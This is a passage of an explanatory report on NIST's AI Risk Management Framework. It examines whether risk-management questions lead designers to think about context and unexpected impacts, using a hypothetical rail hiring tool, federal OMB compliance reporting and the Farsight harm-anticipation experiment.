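# How AI risk management prompts designers to consider context and unexpected impacts

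## What NIST claims, and the terms it uses

AI risk management is the organised work of finding, judging, reducing and monitoring the effects an AI system may have, from the first plans until its owner switches it off. The US government's general guide to this work is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards and measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. In the executive summary, NIST claims that risk management can drive responsible uses and practices by prompting organisations, and the staff who build AI systems or put them to use, to "think more critically about context and potential or unexpected negative and positive impacts".

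The framework is voluntary and covers every sector, and NIST is currently revising it. The claim is modest because it uses the word "can", so a single case of designers thinking harder about a product would make it true. It would be more useful to know how often this happens and whether it changes the product. Nobody can list the effects they do not expect, so prompting can only help with "unexpected" effects that designers could have foreseen with more thought or better advice. To find the rest, an organisation has to watch the system after launch.

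### Risk as a number

NIST uses "risk" more broadly than most people do, to mean a combined measure of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. Those consequences, which NIST also calls impacts, can be good, bad or both, an idea NIST adapted from ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). NIST gives no formula for combining probability and size, but the simplest is to multiply them.

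In an example with invented figures, a clinic is considering buying software to predict which patients will miss their appointments, so that staff can double-book those slots. Staff estimate a 10% chance that the predictions go wrong and the clinic turns away 200 patients who showed up that year. The risk of that harm is 0.10 × 200 = 20 patients turned away. They also estimate an 80% chance that double-booking works and opens up 100 extra appointments, which gives an expected benefit of 0.80 × 100 = 80 appointments. Subtracting the risk from the benefit, the software appears to be worth 60 appointments a year.

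That 60 leaves out most of what a patient would want to know. The software will tend to pick out people who have missed appointments before, such as shift workers or people who depend on an infrequent bus. The clinic double-books their slots, so they wait and sometimes go home unseen, while the extra appointments go to whoever rings first. The sum would still be 60 if the two groups were swapped. The 20 would also be the same whether the clinic was certain to turn away 20 people or had a 10% chance of turning away 200, although it could apologise to 20 people and might struggle to recover from turning away 200.

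NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, warns that measurements can be too simple or miss differences between affected groups, and that organisations can game them. It adds that people who do not use the system directly may also be harmed. NIST does not set a level of acceptable risk and leaves that to the organisation, law and sector rules. It holds that analysis can show that a trade-off exists, but that how to settle it depends on the values at stake.

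NIST says that risk management generally addresses negative impacts, and that its own framework also helps organisations find opportunities to increase positive ones. But the framework still gives benefits less attention than harms. In its discussion of reliability, NIST tells risk managers to prioritise minimising potential negative impacts. A team that looks only for harms is doing what most people would call risk management, but this covers only about half of what the claim describes.

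### Why context changes the answer

ISO 9241-210, ISO's standard for human-centred design, defines the context of use as the "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment". The environment includes social, cultural and organisational surroundings as well as technical and physical ones. The Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces the standard's text unchanged in *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction Part 210 Human Centered Design for Interactive Systems* (2023).

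Suppose a developer trains a text classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to spot abusive comments on a discussion forum. It catches 90% of the abusive comments and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 comments are abusive, the classifier flags 900 of those plus 270 harmless ones, so roughly three flags in four are right. A moderator checks each flagged comment, and a harmless one flagged by mistake appears an hour late.

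An employer then buys the same classifier to screen 10,000 job applications for unprofessional language. Perhaps ten of them are abusive. The classifier flags nine of those and about 300 harmless ones, so 97% of its flags are now wrong, although the code and the error rates haven't changed. One of the 300 might be from a nurse who described dealing with threats from patients. If the employer rejects flagged applications automatically, the nurse loses a chance at a job and never learns why. The recruiter is the user, and the applicants are indirect stakeholders, people a system affects even though they don't use it.

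Keeping the error rates fixed was also a generous assumption, because application letters do not read like forum posts. NIST lists data detached from its original context among the risks that are new or greater with AI.

The example also distinguishes the developer, who builds a system, from the deployer, who uses it. NIST notes that developers often lack information about how customers will use their systems, and that deployers may not realise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. The person who knows about the 3% and the person who knows about the hiring process may therefore work for different companies, and asking only one of them about context will do little good.

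ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets electrical and electronic standards, make a related point in their technical report 24368 on AI ethics. The Bureau of Indian Standards republished it unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Ethical and Societal Concerns* (2023). The report warns that when designers ignore context, a technology can cause serious social harm even if it works perfectly in the technical sense. Improving a classifier would not settle whether an employer should be scoring applicants' language at all.

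### What responsible AI would have a designer ask

NIST says responsible AI practices help align decisions about a system's design, development and use with its intended aim and values. It doesn't specify whose values, but it narrows the question somewhat with three core concepts (human centricity, social responsibility and sustainability) and an expectation that staff will act with professional responsibility. It defines all of these terms except human centricity.

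NIST comes closest to defining human centricity in an appendix on human-centred design, where specialists promote the active involvement of end users and other interested parties and bring the norms of the setting into the design. ISO says "human-centred" instead of "user-centred" to include people other than users, though it acknowledges that in practice people often treat the terms as synonyms. The difference matters a good deal for the job screener, whose user, the recruiter, may be happy just to have fewer applications to read. A designer who took human centricity seriously would ask whom the system acts on and whether anybody has talked to them.

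NIST borrows its definition of social responsibility from the standard ISO 26000, which defines it as an organisation's responsibility "for the impacts of its decisions and activities on society and the environment", exercised through transparent and ethical behaviour. Under this definition, a designer would look beyond the individual customer and ask, for example, what happens to an applicant if fifty employers in the same city buy the same screener, and whether the company would be willing to explain the answer in public. However, ISO 26000 does not oblige anyone to ask these questions. ISO (2020) describes it as guidance without requirements, and calls any claim of certification to it a misrepresentation. Austria's standards institute later wrote a separate, certifiable standard based on the same content, according to BMLUK's *Definition of the International Organization for Standardization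 (ISO)*, a page from an Austrian federal ministry.

Sustainability is a state of the world in which people meet their present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. The wording goes back to the UN's Brundtland Commission of 1987. The ISO/IEC report suggests asking whether anyone has evaluated a system's carbon footprint, taking into account its benefits and any extra consumption it causes. A small text classifier's electricity use hardly matters, but the definition also covers economic and social conditions, so a designer might ask whether employers who filter out beginners today will find experienced people to hire in ten years.

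In the Bureau of Indian Standards text of the ISO/IEC report, the aim of professional responsibility is for individuals who build or deploy AI to recognise how much influence their position gives them over other people and over AI's future. The related questions are whether scientific research supports the correlations the system relies on and whether the technology is fit for purpose in its specific setting. A designer of the job screener would have to ask whether rude language in a letter predicts anything about job performance, and might well conclude that nobody knows.

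The same report asks professionals to think about misuse, disuse and abuse, which it defines narrowly. Misuse is relying on a system too much, disuse is relying on it too little, and abuse includes using it for something its makers never designed or tested it for. By that definition, the employer in the example is abusing a forum tool, even if it means well. Disuse is relevant to NIST's claim because it treats a missed benefit as a bad outcome. If a hospital's doctors ignore an accurate warning system, for example, a list of the system's harms would miss the problem.

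### The link to human-centred design

Designers studied context long before anyone asked them to manage AI risk. ISO 9241-210 divides human-centred design into four linked activities: understanding the context of use, specifying what users require, producing designs, and evaluating them. The first supplies much of what the others need, but a project can start with any of them. For instance, a team can begin with evaluation if users are already complaining about a system. The standard requires the team to identify the relevant groups of users and other stakeholders, and to describe their goals and constraints. It is more demanding about users than about other stakeholders, since its principle of involvement throughout design applies to users.

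Human-centred design overlaps heavily with what NIST wants designers to think about, but it relies less on thinking. ISO requires evaluation from the user's perspective and prefers to have real users try things out where practical. It also allows experts to inspect a design by putting themselves in the user's place, which is cheaper and can cover a wider range of users. But the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the standard warns that the results become less reliable as the gap in knowledge and experience between inspectors and users grows. A designer who answers a questionnaire about strangers' lives is in much the same position. ISO also recommends long-term monitoring, because some effects only become visible after people have used a system for a while.

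### Where the idea comes from

NIST's framework tries to combine impact assessment, which starts from the people and places a project will affect, with general risk management, which starts from the organisation and its objectives. An impact assessment is a structured written examination of likely benefits, harms and remedies, done before the project is built. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst traces the technique to the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which also covered private projects that needed federal money or permits, so companies have been writing impact assessments for as long as governments have. Regulators and researchers later applied the method to privacy, human rights, criminal sentencing and police technology. From 2018 researchers were proposing it for algorithms, and Canada's government adopted it for automated decisions. ISO 31000 describes risk management as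 coordinated activity to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk, and ISO and IEC have since adapted that approach for AI in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 23894.

Selbst sees two purposes in algorithmic impact assessment: to get builders to think methodically about a system before it goes into use, while changes are still easy to make, and to record decisions and reasons for later accountability and better policy. He expects the early thinking to improve designs only in organisations that feel some social obligation, and to do little in firms that merely want to comply. He argues that the record is worth having either way. The benefit NIST claims for its framework is almost exactly the first purpose, the one Selbst doubts. NIST partly agrees with him. It says that using the framework will not by itself create the right culture or incentives, and that effective risk management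 needs commitment from senior people. Neither position establishes how many organisations have that commitment.

### Four steps

NIST's sentence runs several events together. For the claim to matter in practice, four things have to happen:

1. Someone asks the designers a question about context or effects.
2. The designers notice something they had missed.
3. The organisation changes a decision. It might redesign, restrict, delay or drop the system, or extend it to people who would benefit.
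4. People end up better off than they would otherwise have been.

In NIST's sentence, "prompting" refers to the question, "think more critically" to the noticing, and "drive responsible uses and practices" to the changed decision. NIST does not promise there that anyone will end up better off, although it says elsewhere that it wants society to benefit from AI while being protected from its harms.

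Any step between the questionnaire and a better outcome can fail. A team can paste in last year's answers. A designer can spot the problem with the nurse's application but have no authority to fix it. The employer can respond by having a recruiter review every flag, and the recruiter can click "reject" all 309 times. Decisions can also change for reasons unrelated to the questionnaire, such as a lawsuit that makes the employer drop the screener. A changed decision is therefore weak evidence that the questionnaire worked, unless the change can be traced to the question.

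NIST had not tested these claims when it published the framework. It left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure whether AI systems become more trustworthy, to future work. It listed nine benefits that users of the framework should expect, such as better awareness of trade-offs, clearer go/no-go decisions and more contextual knowledge. All nine are changes inside the organisation, which could achieve them without knowing whether the people its systems affect were any better off.

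Evidence for one step is only weak evidence for the next. An experiment can show that a prompt made designers notice more without showing any effect on products. A completed government form shows only that someone answered its questions. This report therefore counts each of the following cases only towards the steps for which it has evidence, and applies the same rule to benefits and harms.

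## The NIST framework's questions about context and impact

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the practical part of the framework, consists mostly of tables of outcomes that NIST wants organisations to achieve, grouped under four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies across the other three. Map establishes a particular system's context and possible effects, Measure tests and tracks those effects, and Manage covers the response. NIST says the entries are not a checklist or a fixed sequence, although it expects most organisations to set up Govern first and then start on Map. Most of the questions about context are in Map.

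A hypothetical case in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) makes Map easier to follow. A publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees wants to hire Rail Operations Controllers, a safety-critical job, in 20 regions, but its human resources (HR) staff have little time to read the many applications. A vendor offers a tool that gives each applicant a predicted job-success score and ranks them all, plus a chatbot that answers the screeners' questions about individual candidates. Because the case is hypothetical, it can show how Map's questions work but not whether they help. The paper does not follow NIST's categories, but most of the case's details fit them.

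### The five parts of Map

In Map 1, NIST wants the organisation to understand and document the system's purpose, potential benefits, setting and users, the laws and norms that apply, and how the system may affect individuals, communities, society and the planet. The rail company would write that the tool ranks applicants before interview, and that the vendor promises faster and more consistent shortlisting. It would also have to write down its assumptions, including that the applicants who score highly are the ones who can keep trains moving when a signal fails at rush hour. Holmes and colleagues suspect that the tool's criteria may not match the skills needed to manage disruption.

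The rest of Map 1 covers who does the mapping, the organisation's mission, the system's business value, how much risk the organisation will accept, and what the system must do. NIST gives the sample requirement "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". The rail tool's users are the HR screeners, but the privacy at risk is mostly the applicants', so a team that copied the sample word for word would protect the screeners and leave out the applicants.

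Under Map 2, the organisation names the task and the method, and documents the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output. The rail tool combines two methods that fail in different ways. A bad score can rank a good candidate 60th, while a bad chatbot summary can lead a screener to misjudge a good application. NIST also includes scientific integrity under Map 2, such as whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A job-success score might predict who will stay for two years or whom a certain manager will like, rather than who will handle an emergency well.

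Map 3 covers expected benefits and costs, compared with suitable benchmarks. The obvious benchmark for the rail company is its current hiring process, which has its own delays and biases. NIST includes non-monetary costs, such as the effect of a wrong rejection on the applicant. It also asks the organisation to define a limited scope for the system and to plan for operator training and human oversight. The rail company's tool is meant to rank applicants before interviews and support screeners. If a manager later used the scores to decide promotions, that use would be outside the mapped scope.

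Map 4 deals with components from other companies, which in this case means the whole tool. Its heading mentions both risks and benefits, but its two entries cover only risks (such as infringing intellectual property) and the controls on them. This small omission can matter in practice, because the vendor may have tested the tool for bias more thoroughly than a mid-sized rail operator could, and a team that followed the entries literally would have no reason to check.

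In Map 5, the organisation estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each beneficial or harmful effect it has identified, the same two quantities used in the missed-appointments sum. The estimates can draw on expected use, experience with similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outside the team. Other AI screening tools have already shown harmful bias, so the rail company would have some evidence to use. NIST mentions unanticipated impacts in only the last of Map's 18 entries, which is about keeping in regular contact with the relevant people and using their feedback. NIST therefore relies more on feedback than on further analysis to find unexpected impacts, which seems right but is not quite what its claim describes.

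Fifteen of Map's 18 entries call for documentation. Only one, Map 1.6, calls for design decisions to take social implications into account. This is partly because acting on risks belongs to Manage, but an organisation could still complete nearly all of Map by writing things down. Four entries mention benefits to somebody, and a fifth concerns value to the business.

NIST's Playbook, a voluntary online companion to the framework, gives more concrete advice. In the *Map* chapter, NIST suggests that teams look for alternatives that do not use AI. The rail company could shorten its application form, set every applicant the same exercise about a blocked line, or hire two more screeners. NIST also suggests working out how a technical change affects later decisions. It uses hiring as an example, asking how many candidates would gain or lose an interview if developers changed what a model optimises.

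### From a worry to something countable

A team can answer all of Map's questions in vague language. An answer like "Staff may rely on the tool too much" is true of almost any tool, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to check. Holmes and colleagues propose context specification to turn such worries into constructs, by which they mean named and defined properties that an evaluator can look for in a particular setting.

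The process begins with information about the setting, the system and the people involved. In the rail example, the evaluation team maps the hiring process, reads policies and the vendor's documents, and interviews staff. It then groups what people say into constructs and works out what evidence would be relevant to each. The constructs and questions below come from the paper, though the questions are shortened. The evidence about reading order and overrides (cases where a screener departs from the ranking) also comes from the paper. The other evidence is what a company might reasonably count.

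| What people at the company ask | Construct | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save my staff time or make rework? | Productivity | Hours spent per vacancy before and after, including time spent correcting the tool |
| Are employees leaning on it and losing skills? | Over-reliance | How often screeners override the ranking, and in which direction; whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application |
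| Is liability moving to frontline workers? | Accountability | Whether the company records overrides; who has to answer for a bad hire |
| Who keeps benefiting, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Which applicants gain or lose interviews compared with the old process |

The team also writes down plausible ways the system's behaviour could lead to a result in the world, which Holmes and colleagues call linking mechanisms. At the rail company, the ranking determines which applications a screener sees first. The screener is short of time, cannot see how the tool reached its scores, and works in an office where people have begun to trust the top names by default. The screener may therefore never read a strong application ranked 60th, even though the tool itself has rejected no one. The team records all of this in a short document called the Context Brief, along with the points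 where somebody has to make a decision and any open questions.

A model benchmark, a standard test that compares a system's outputs with expected answers, would not detect that route. Suppose the tool sorts 100 applicants into "interview" and "reject" and gets 90 of them right. Screeners in the northern region accept every result, so the company also gets 90 right. On the coast, screeners read each application, reverse 8 of the 10 mistakes and change nothing else, so the company gets 98 right. Screeners in the capital reverse the same 8 mistakes but also 12 correct results, which leaves 86 right, fewer than the tool gets on its own.

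The benchmark score is 90 in all three regions, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Counting overrides wouldn't be enough to judge the results either, because the capital has the most overrides (20, against 8 on the coast and none in the north) and the worst results. The sample brief therefore includes the direction of overrides as well as their frequency. To get such figures, the company would need experienced controllers to judge a sample of applications again without seeing the ranking, which takes far longer than running a benchmark.

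Holmes and colleagues accept that computer-only tests, such as benchmarks, can be enough for behaviour that doesn't depend on the people using the system. For example, the rail company could send the tool pairs of applications that are identical except for the names and see whether the scores differ, without involving any screeners.

By the end of the rail example, the company has better questions but has not yet answered them. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a 2026 conference, sets out six stages, starting with specifying the context. Evaluators then plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, explain them to decision-makers and keep monitoring. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish a model's immediate outputs from the changes in daily work that follow, and from slower effects on things like productivity. In their example, a school worries that teachers and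 pupils will rely on a chatbot instead of their own judgement, which no single answer from the chatbot would reveal. They concede that many teams may not be able to sustain this work alone.

Holmes and colleagues also have not shown that the first stage works under real budgets and deadlines, which they leave to future work. They expect some trouble because the method needs decent internal records, which organisations often lack, and because office politics may limit what people will say or allow others to write down.

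### Deciding whether to go ahead

Once an organisation has completed Map, NIST expects it to know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. If it goes ahead, the organisation continues with Measure and Manage, and returns to Map as the context, capabilities or effects change. The Playbook advises each organisation to set a maximum level of risk, above which it will not deploy a system or will retire it early.

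NIST adds that an organisation may consider a no-go if mapping the risks is "prohibitively difficult". This is probably the boldest suggestion in the chapter, because it makes ignorance of the risks a reason to stop. Applied strictly, it would also block some good systems, since the risks of anything new are hard to map, and a cautious company would deploy only what its competitors had already tried. But few organisations will feel bound by it, because NIST says only that a no-go "may be considered".

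The Playbook also advises listening to stakeholders' feedback but keeping the decision independent of their financial and reputational interests. That could be awkward at the rail company if the managers who receive the evaluation also chose the vendor. The company could guard against this by setting a threshold before any pilot, because without one a manager who wants the tool can find a reason to be satisfied with almost any result. For example, it might decide to stop if screeners depart from the ranking in fewer than one in 50 borderline cases, since the tool would then in effect be doing the shortlisting. Holmes and colleagues suggest no such number, but they intend the brief to inform decisions about piloting, expanding or retiring a system.

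### Whom the organisation has to ask

The rail example lists applicants among the affected groups, but its interviews are with HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and its sample brief names only screeners, a hiring manager and a representative of the operations department. Nobody in the example asks a rejected applicant who benefits and who takes on risk. Holmes and colleagues also allow a language model as a light substitute when people are hard to reach directly, though they say that learning about unwritten knowledge, such as informal workarounds, usually requires talking to the people who have it.

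The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, raised this problem in September 2022, before NIST had finished the framework. Its response to the second draft was *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). That draft gave end users and affected people "an important consultative role" towards the framework's main audiences, the organisations and staff who do the work. The ACLU argued that affected communities should be key decision-makers. It also wanted people to be able to opt out without penalty, correct false information and contest decisions.

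NIST kept consultation in the final Core. Under Measure 1.3, organisations consult affected communities in support of assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation with a higher risk tolerance can consult less. In the introduction to Map, NIST says engagement may vary with the system's risk level, the internal team's make-up and the organisation's policies. Under Govern, organisations should collect outside feedback and, once it has been adjudicated, regularly build it into design. None of these passages gives affected communities a vote or a veto.

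The ACLU's letter also called for more guidance on whether to build an AI system at all, including alternatives without AI. The published framework and Playbook cover this through the go/no-go decision and the suggestion to look for non-AI solutions. It is unclear whether the letter influenced either document.

There is a case for NIST's position, since the rail company is legally responsible for its hiring and it isn't obvious who would vote on behalf of several hundred competing applicants. Consultation may well be enough to notice problems, because the company can learn that the tool marks people down for a career break just by listening. The ACLU's objection is much stronger when it comes to getting the company to act on what it hears, because applicants who have only been consulted can do nothing if the company uses the tool anyway.

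### The revision in progress

This section describes version 1.0 of the framework, the only complete version. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST reports this on its site, above the old text. It had published no revision by early December 2026, and it plans to update the Playbook only after it revises the framework.

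How much would change depends on how literally NIST takes the instruction. Map does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change", so a narrow edit would leave in place its questions about effects on communities, society and the planet. It would also keep Measure 2.12, under which organisations assess the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing AI models. A broader edit might treat Measure 2.12 as a climate provision and delete it. The executive summary would still list sustainability as a core concept of responsible AI, but the framework would include hardly any tasks related to it. This would make little difference to the rail company, since ranking a few hundred applicants uses a trivial amount of energy, but a developer training a large model would lose one of the few prompts to work out its environmental footprint.

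The instruction on diversity bears more directly on the questions about social effects. Govern 3 has "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in its heading, and under Map 1.2 the people who establish the context should reflect demographic diversity and broad experience of the field and of users. NIST gives a practical reason in the Playbook. A mixed team brings assumptions into the open because of how the group behaves, not what any one member believes. If the rail company's team includes someone who has returned to work after raising children, the team is more likely to ask what the tool does with a five-year gap in a CV. Without those passages, Map 5 would still cover effects on groups, but NIST would give less guidance on who should help identify them.

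Removing the word "misinformation" presumably matters more for NIST's separate 2024 guidance on generative AI than for the Map function. A chatbot that invents a qualification for a candidate is inaccurate whether or not the framework uses that word.

NIST is still adding to the framework, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a version for operators of critical infrastructure, which might well interest a real railway. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*. NIST has retitled its 2017 web page *Super intelligence*, but the page still uses the framework's original name.

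### When the questions are compulsory

NIST collects examples of organisations that use the framework, but these are evidence only of adoption. To find out whether adoption changes outcomes, researchers would have to compare the systems of organisations that use the framework, and their effects on people, with those of similar organisations that don't. NIST left such evaluations to future work, and the rail example cannot serve as one.

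US federal agencies had to answer many of the same questions by a fixed date. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, fraud detection in public benefits and pre-employment screening for federal jobs, but agencies can rebut the presumption in writing. Agencies had 365 days to comply, and OMB told them to discontinue any high-impact use that did not.

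One of the practices is an impact assessment before deployment. The agency first has to state the system's purpose and expected benefit, support them with metrics or qualitative analysis, and compare the system with its current process. The assessment then covers the quality of the data, the possible effects on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, the planned measures against harm, the costs and expected savings, and a schedule for reassessment. OMB also wants agencies to consider the effects of not using AI, which include missed benefits. On this point the memorandum is more even-handed than NIST's framework, although the memorandum's list of harms is narrower and leaves out the environment.

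OMB also links the assessment to a decision more closely than NIST does. Someone inside the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment and notes any gaps. Those comments go to a named official, who must sign to accept the risk. At the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, a board chaired by the director meets at least quarterly to review impact assessments and approve a system's move between development phases, according to the agency's compliance plan. Once a high-impact system is running, an agency must monitor it for unforeseen circumstances and changes of context, and give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, which is part of what the ACLU had asked NIST for.

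FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, contacted 28 agencies about the April 3, 2026, deadline and reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that assist with colonoscopies and breast exams, and stopped using four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything that did not comply. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation, and Commerce (which includes NIST) had neither posted updated inventories nor replied to FedScoop.

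Some agencies dealt with the requirements by reclassifying their systems. The Department of Energy changed two Microsoft Copilot assistants to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may have been correct, because an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anybody's rights, but they also exempted the systems from the assessment.

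The withdrawals at Veterans Affairs and Labor are the most relevant to NIST's claim because they look like changed decisions, but FedScoop does not connect any of them to an assessment's findings. An agency that withdraws a system because it couldn't finish the paperwork by April 3 has not necessarily noticed anything new about the system. Withdrawal is also not always good, since a medical tool that works helps nobody if it isn't used. The episode does show that a deadline with a penalty gets many agencies to fill in the fields, though several large departments will still miss the deadline.

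Agencies can also lawfully avoid the questions. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Waivers were rare in the spring of 2026. The Department of Energy had one, which let it skip the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In October, the Department of Homeland Security went further with a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026).

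For hiring tools, the definition of "high-impact" matters more than the waivers. In August 2026, OPM advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM was partly concerned that overcautious agencies were making federal hiring slower and worse. It reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the AI is not a principal basis for the decision. OMB's text partly supports this, because AI can be part of a hiring process without being the principal basis for the outcome. But OMB also wrote that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that summaries and recommendations about a candidate would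 logically have a large bearing on the decision, but the safeguards would not apply.

A federal agency that bought the rail company's tool could probably use OPM's reasoning to skip the impact assessment, by arguing that a screener reviews every ranking. But the screeners in the rail example are rushed, can't see how the tool reaches its scores, and have got used to trusting the top names. The evaluation was meant to find out whether they review anything independently, and an agency following OPM's advice would have to assume the answer before deciding whether to do the evaluation.

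## Experiments on what prompts do to designers' thinking

Researchers can give groups of designers different kinds of help and compare what they come up with. These experiments can show whether designers noticed anything they would otherwise have missed, which completed forms cannot show.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) reported an early experiment of this sort in *FARSIGHT*. They built a tool for people who make AI applications by writing plain-language instructions for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. (Such instructions are usually called prompts, a sense unrelated to NIST's "prompting".) Many of these people have no training in AI, and few seem to think about harm while they work. Before designing the tool, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they typically considered harms at this stage,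 while three of the four with that expertise said they did.

### A warning symbol and a tree of harms

Farsight runs inside the program where the user writes the instruction, and first shows a small warning symbol. It turns the instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares that list with those for more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The symbol shows the number of remotely relevant reports in orange and moderately relevant reports in red.

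The symbol measures how closely an application resembles past reported problems, so an application that could hurt people in a way nobody has reported yet may get no warning. This is a limitation because designers are least likely to expect those effects.

Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with headlines about the related incidents and a list of possible uses of the application. A language model writes the list and sorts it into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses, each with one possible harm. The last part of the tool is a tree with a summary of the application at its root. The user clicks to add branches for the application's uses, then for the stakeholders in each use, then for the harms to each stakeholder. The tree has no branches for benefits. In a worked example, a teacher is building a tool that comments on essays. One path runs from the tool to teachers who use it for feedback,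 then to their students, and then to the harm that the comments feel impersonal because the AI has no information about the students. The user can delete silly suggestions, rewrite any box, and have the model redo everything below it.

### Before and after at Google

The main experiment had 42 volunteers from Google's US staff, half of them software engineers. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing ways an AI email summariser could harm someone, without an aid. They then spent up to 25 minutes on a classifier that detects toxic comments, with an aid. Finally, they worked on a tool that summarises articles, again without an aid. The two summarisers are similar enough that Wang and colleagues could compare the first and last lists to see what people had learned from the aid.

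Fourteen people used the full version of Farsight, and another 14 used a light version without the tree. The remaining 14 used a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions for anticipating harm with an academic list of 20 kinds of harm. Each group comprised two conditions of seven people, because 28 of the participants later tried a different aid on a maths tutor.

People working alone named an average of 2.42 more harms after using the full version of Farsight than they had at the start. Those who used the light version named 3.00 more, and those who used the guide named 0.14 fewer. Cohen's d, which measures a change relative to how much people in the sample vary, was 1.21 for the full version and 1.27 for the light one. Researchers usually consider values above 0.8 large.

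These results are impressive for 25 minutes' work, but the comparison with the guide probably overstates Farsight's advantage a little. Three people did noticeably worse after the guide, and Wang and colleagues suspect that reading it had tired them out. Nobody did the middle exercise without an aid, so it is unclear how much people improve by doing a similar task twice. People who had just seen a screen full of AI-generated harms may also have concluded that the researchers wanted long lists. Still, the guide's users had the same practice and instructions, so practice alone is unlikely to explain a gain of two or three harms.

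Surprisingly, the light version produced the larger gain on this measure, although Wang and colleagues write that the full tool was more effective across all measures. With 14 people in each group, the gap between 2.42 and 3.00 may well be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that people need the tree to produce longer lists.

While using the aids, participants recorded about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This is weaker evidence about their thinking, because Farsight's users could pick harms that the model had written.

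### Thinking about the people who use it

The kinds of items on the lists also changed. At first, most participants started with ways a feature could fail, such as a wrong summary, an invented fact or a data leak. By the end, more of them started by imagining who would use the feature and for what. One participant said the first exercise had been about "protecting the AI company" and the last about end users.

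All three aids had this effect, including the written guide. They also led more people to consider high-stakes uses and indirect stakeholders. The full version of Farsight had the largest effect on consideration of indirect stakeholders and cascading harms, meaning harms that follow from other harms, and the tree may have helped here. The light version, which names only one direct stakeholder for each use, did slightly worse than the guide on indirect stakeholders. So the guide changed how people approached the task even though it didn't lengthen their lists, an effect that counting harms alone would have missed.

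The best example is the toxicity classifier, which Farsight sometimes suggested human resources departments might use to screen job applicants. As in the earlier classifier example, a tool meant for forums would be used in hiring. Participants usually hadn't expected this use. One then reasoned that the classifier would wrongly reject more people from under-represented groups and so damage the employer's efforts to hire a more diverse staff. Another thought the employer would lose money in the long run by turning away good candidates.

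Designers who had been thinking about a program started to think about its context, which is very close to what NIST claims. But they were guessing about that context. Some assumed the employer would run the classifier on applicants' social media, and others assumed it would use only their cover letters. Nobody in the room knew, and they would have learned more by asking one recruiter than by spending another hour with the tool.

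### How likely and how severe

A longer list could just contain more far-fetched harms, so Wang and colleagues had seven people with experience in responsible AI rate the 989 harms that participants had recorded across all the exercises. Three raters scored each harm for likelihood and severity on a four-point scale. Average scores did not change significantly after participants used any of the aids, and Wang and colleagues conclude that people found more harms of the same quality.

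But the raters hardly agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. One harm, that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, got likelihood scores of 1, 4 and 3 from its three raters. With scores this noisy, the harms could have become somewhat better or worse without anyone detecting it.

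Four of the seven raters also co-wrote the paper, but this is less of a concern because the rating sheet did not show which aid each harm came from. Noise in the ratings is a bigger problem, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating them as the only evidence of the approach's value.

The disagreement raises doubts about the estimates of likelihood and magnitude in NIST's Map 5. If experienced people looking at the same sentence can barely agree on either, the numbers in a company's risk assessment may depend mostly on who filled it in. Better information would presumably help. None of the raters took part as a journalism specialist, for example, and Wang and colleagues suggest bringing in people from the groups an application might affect.

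### Designers who would rather not

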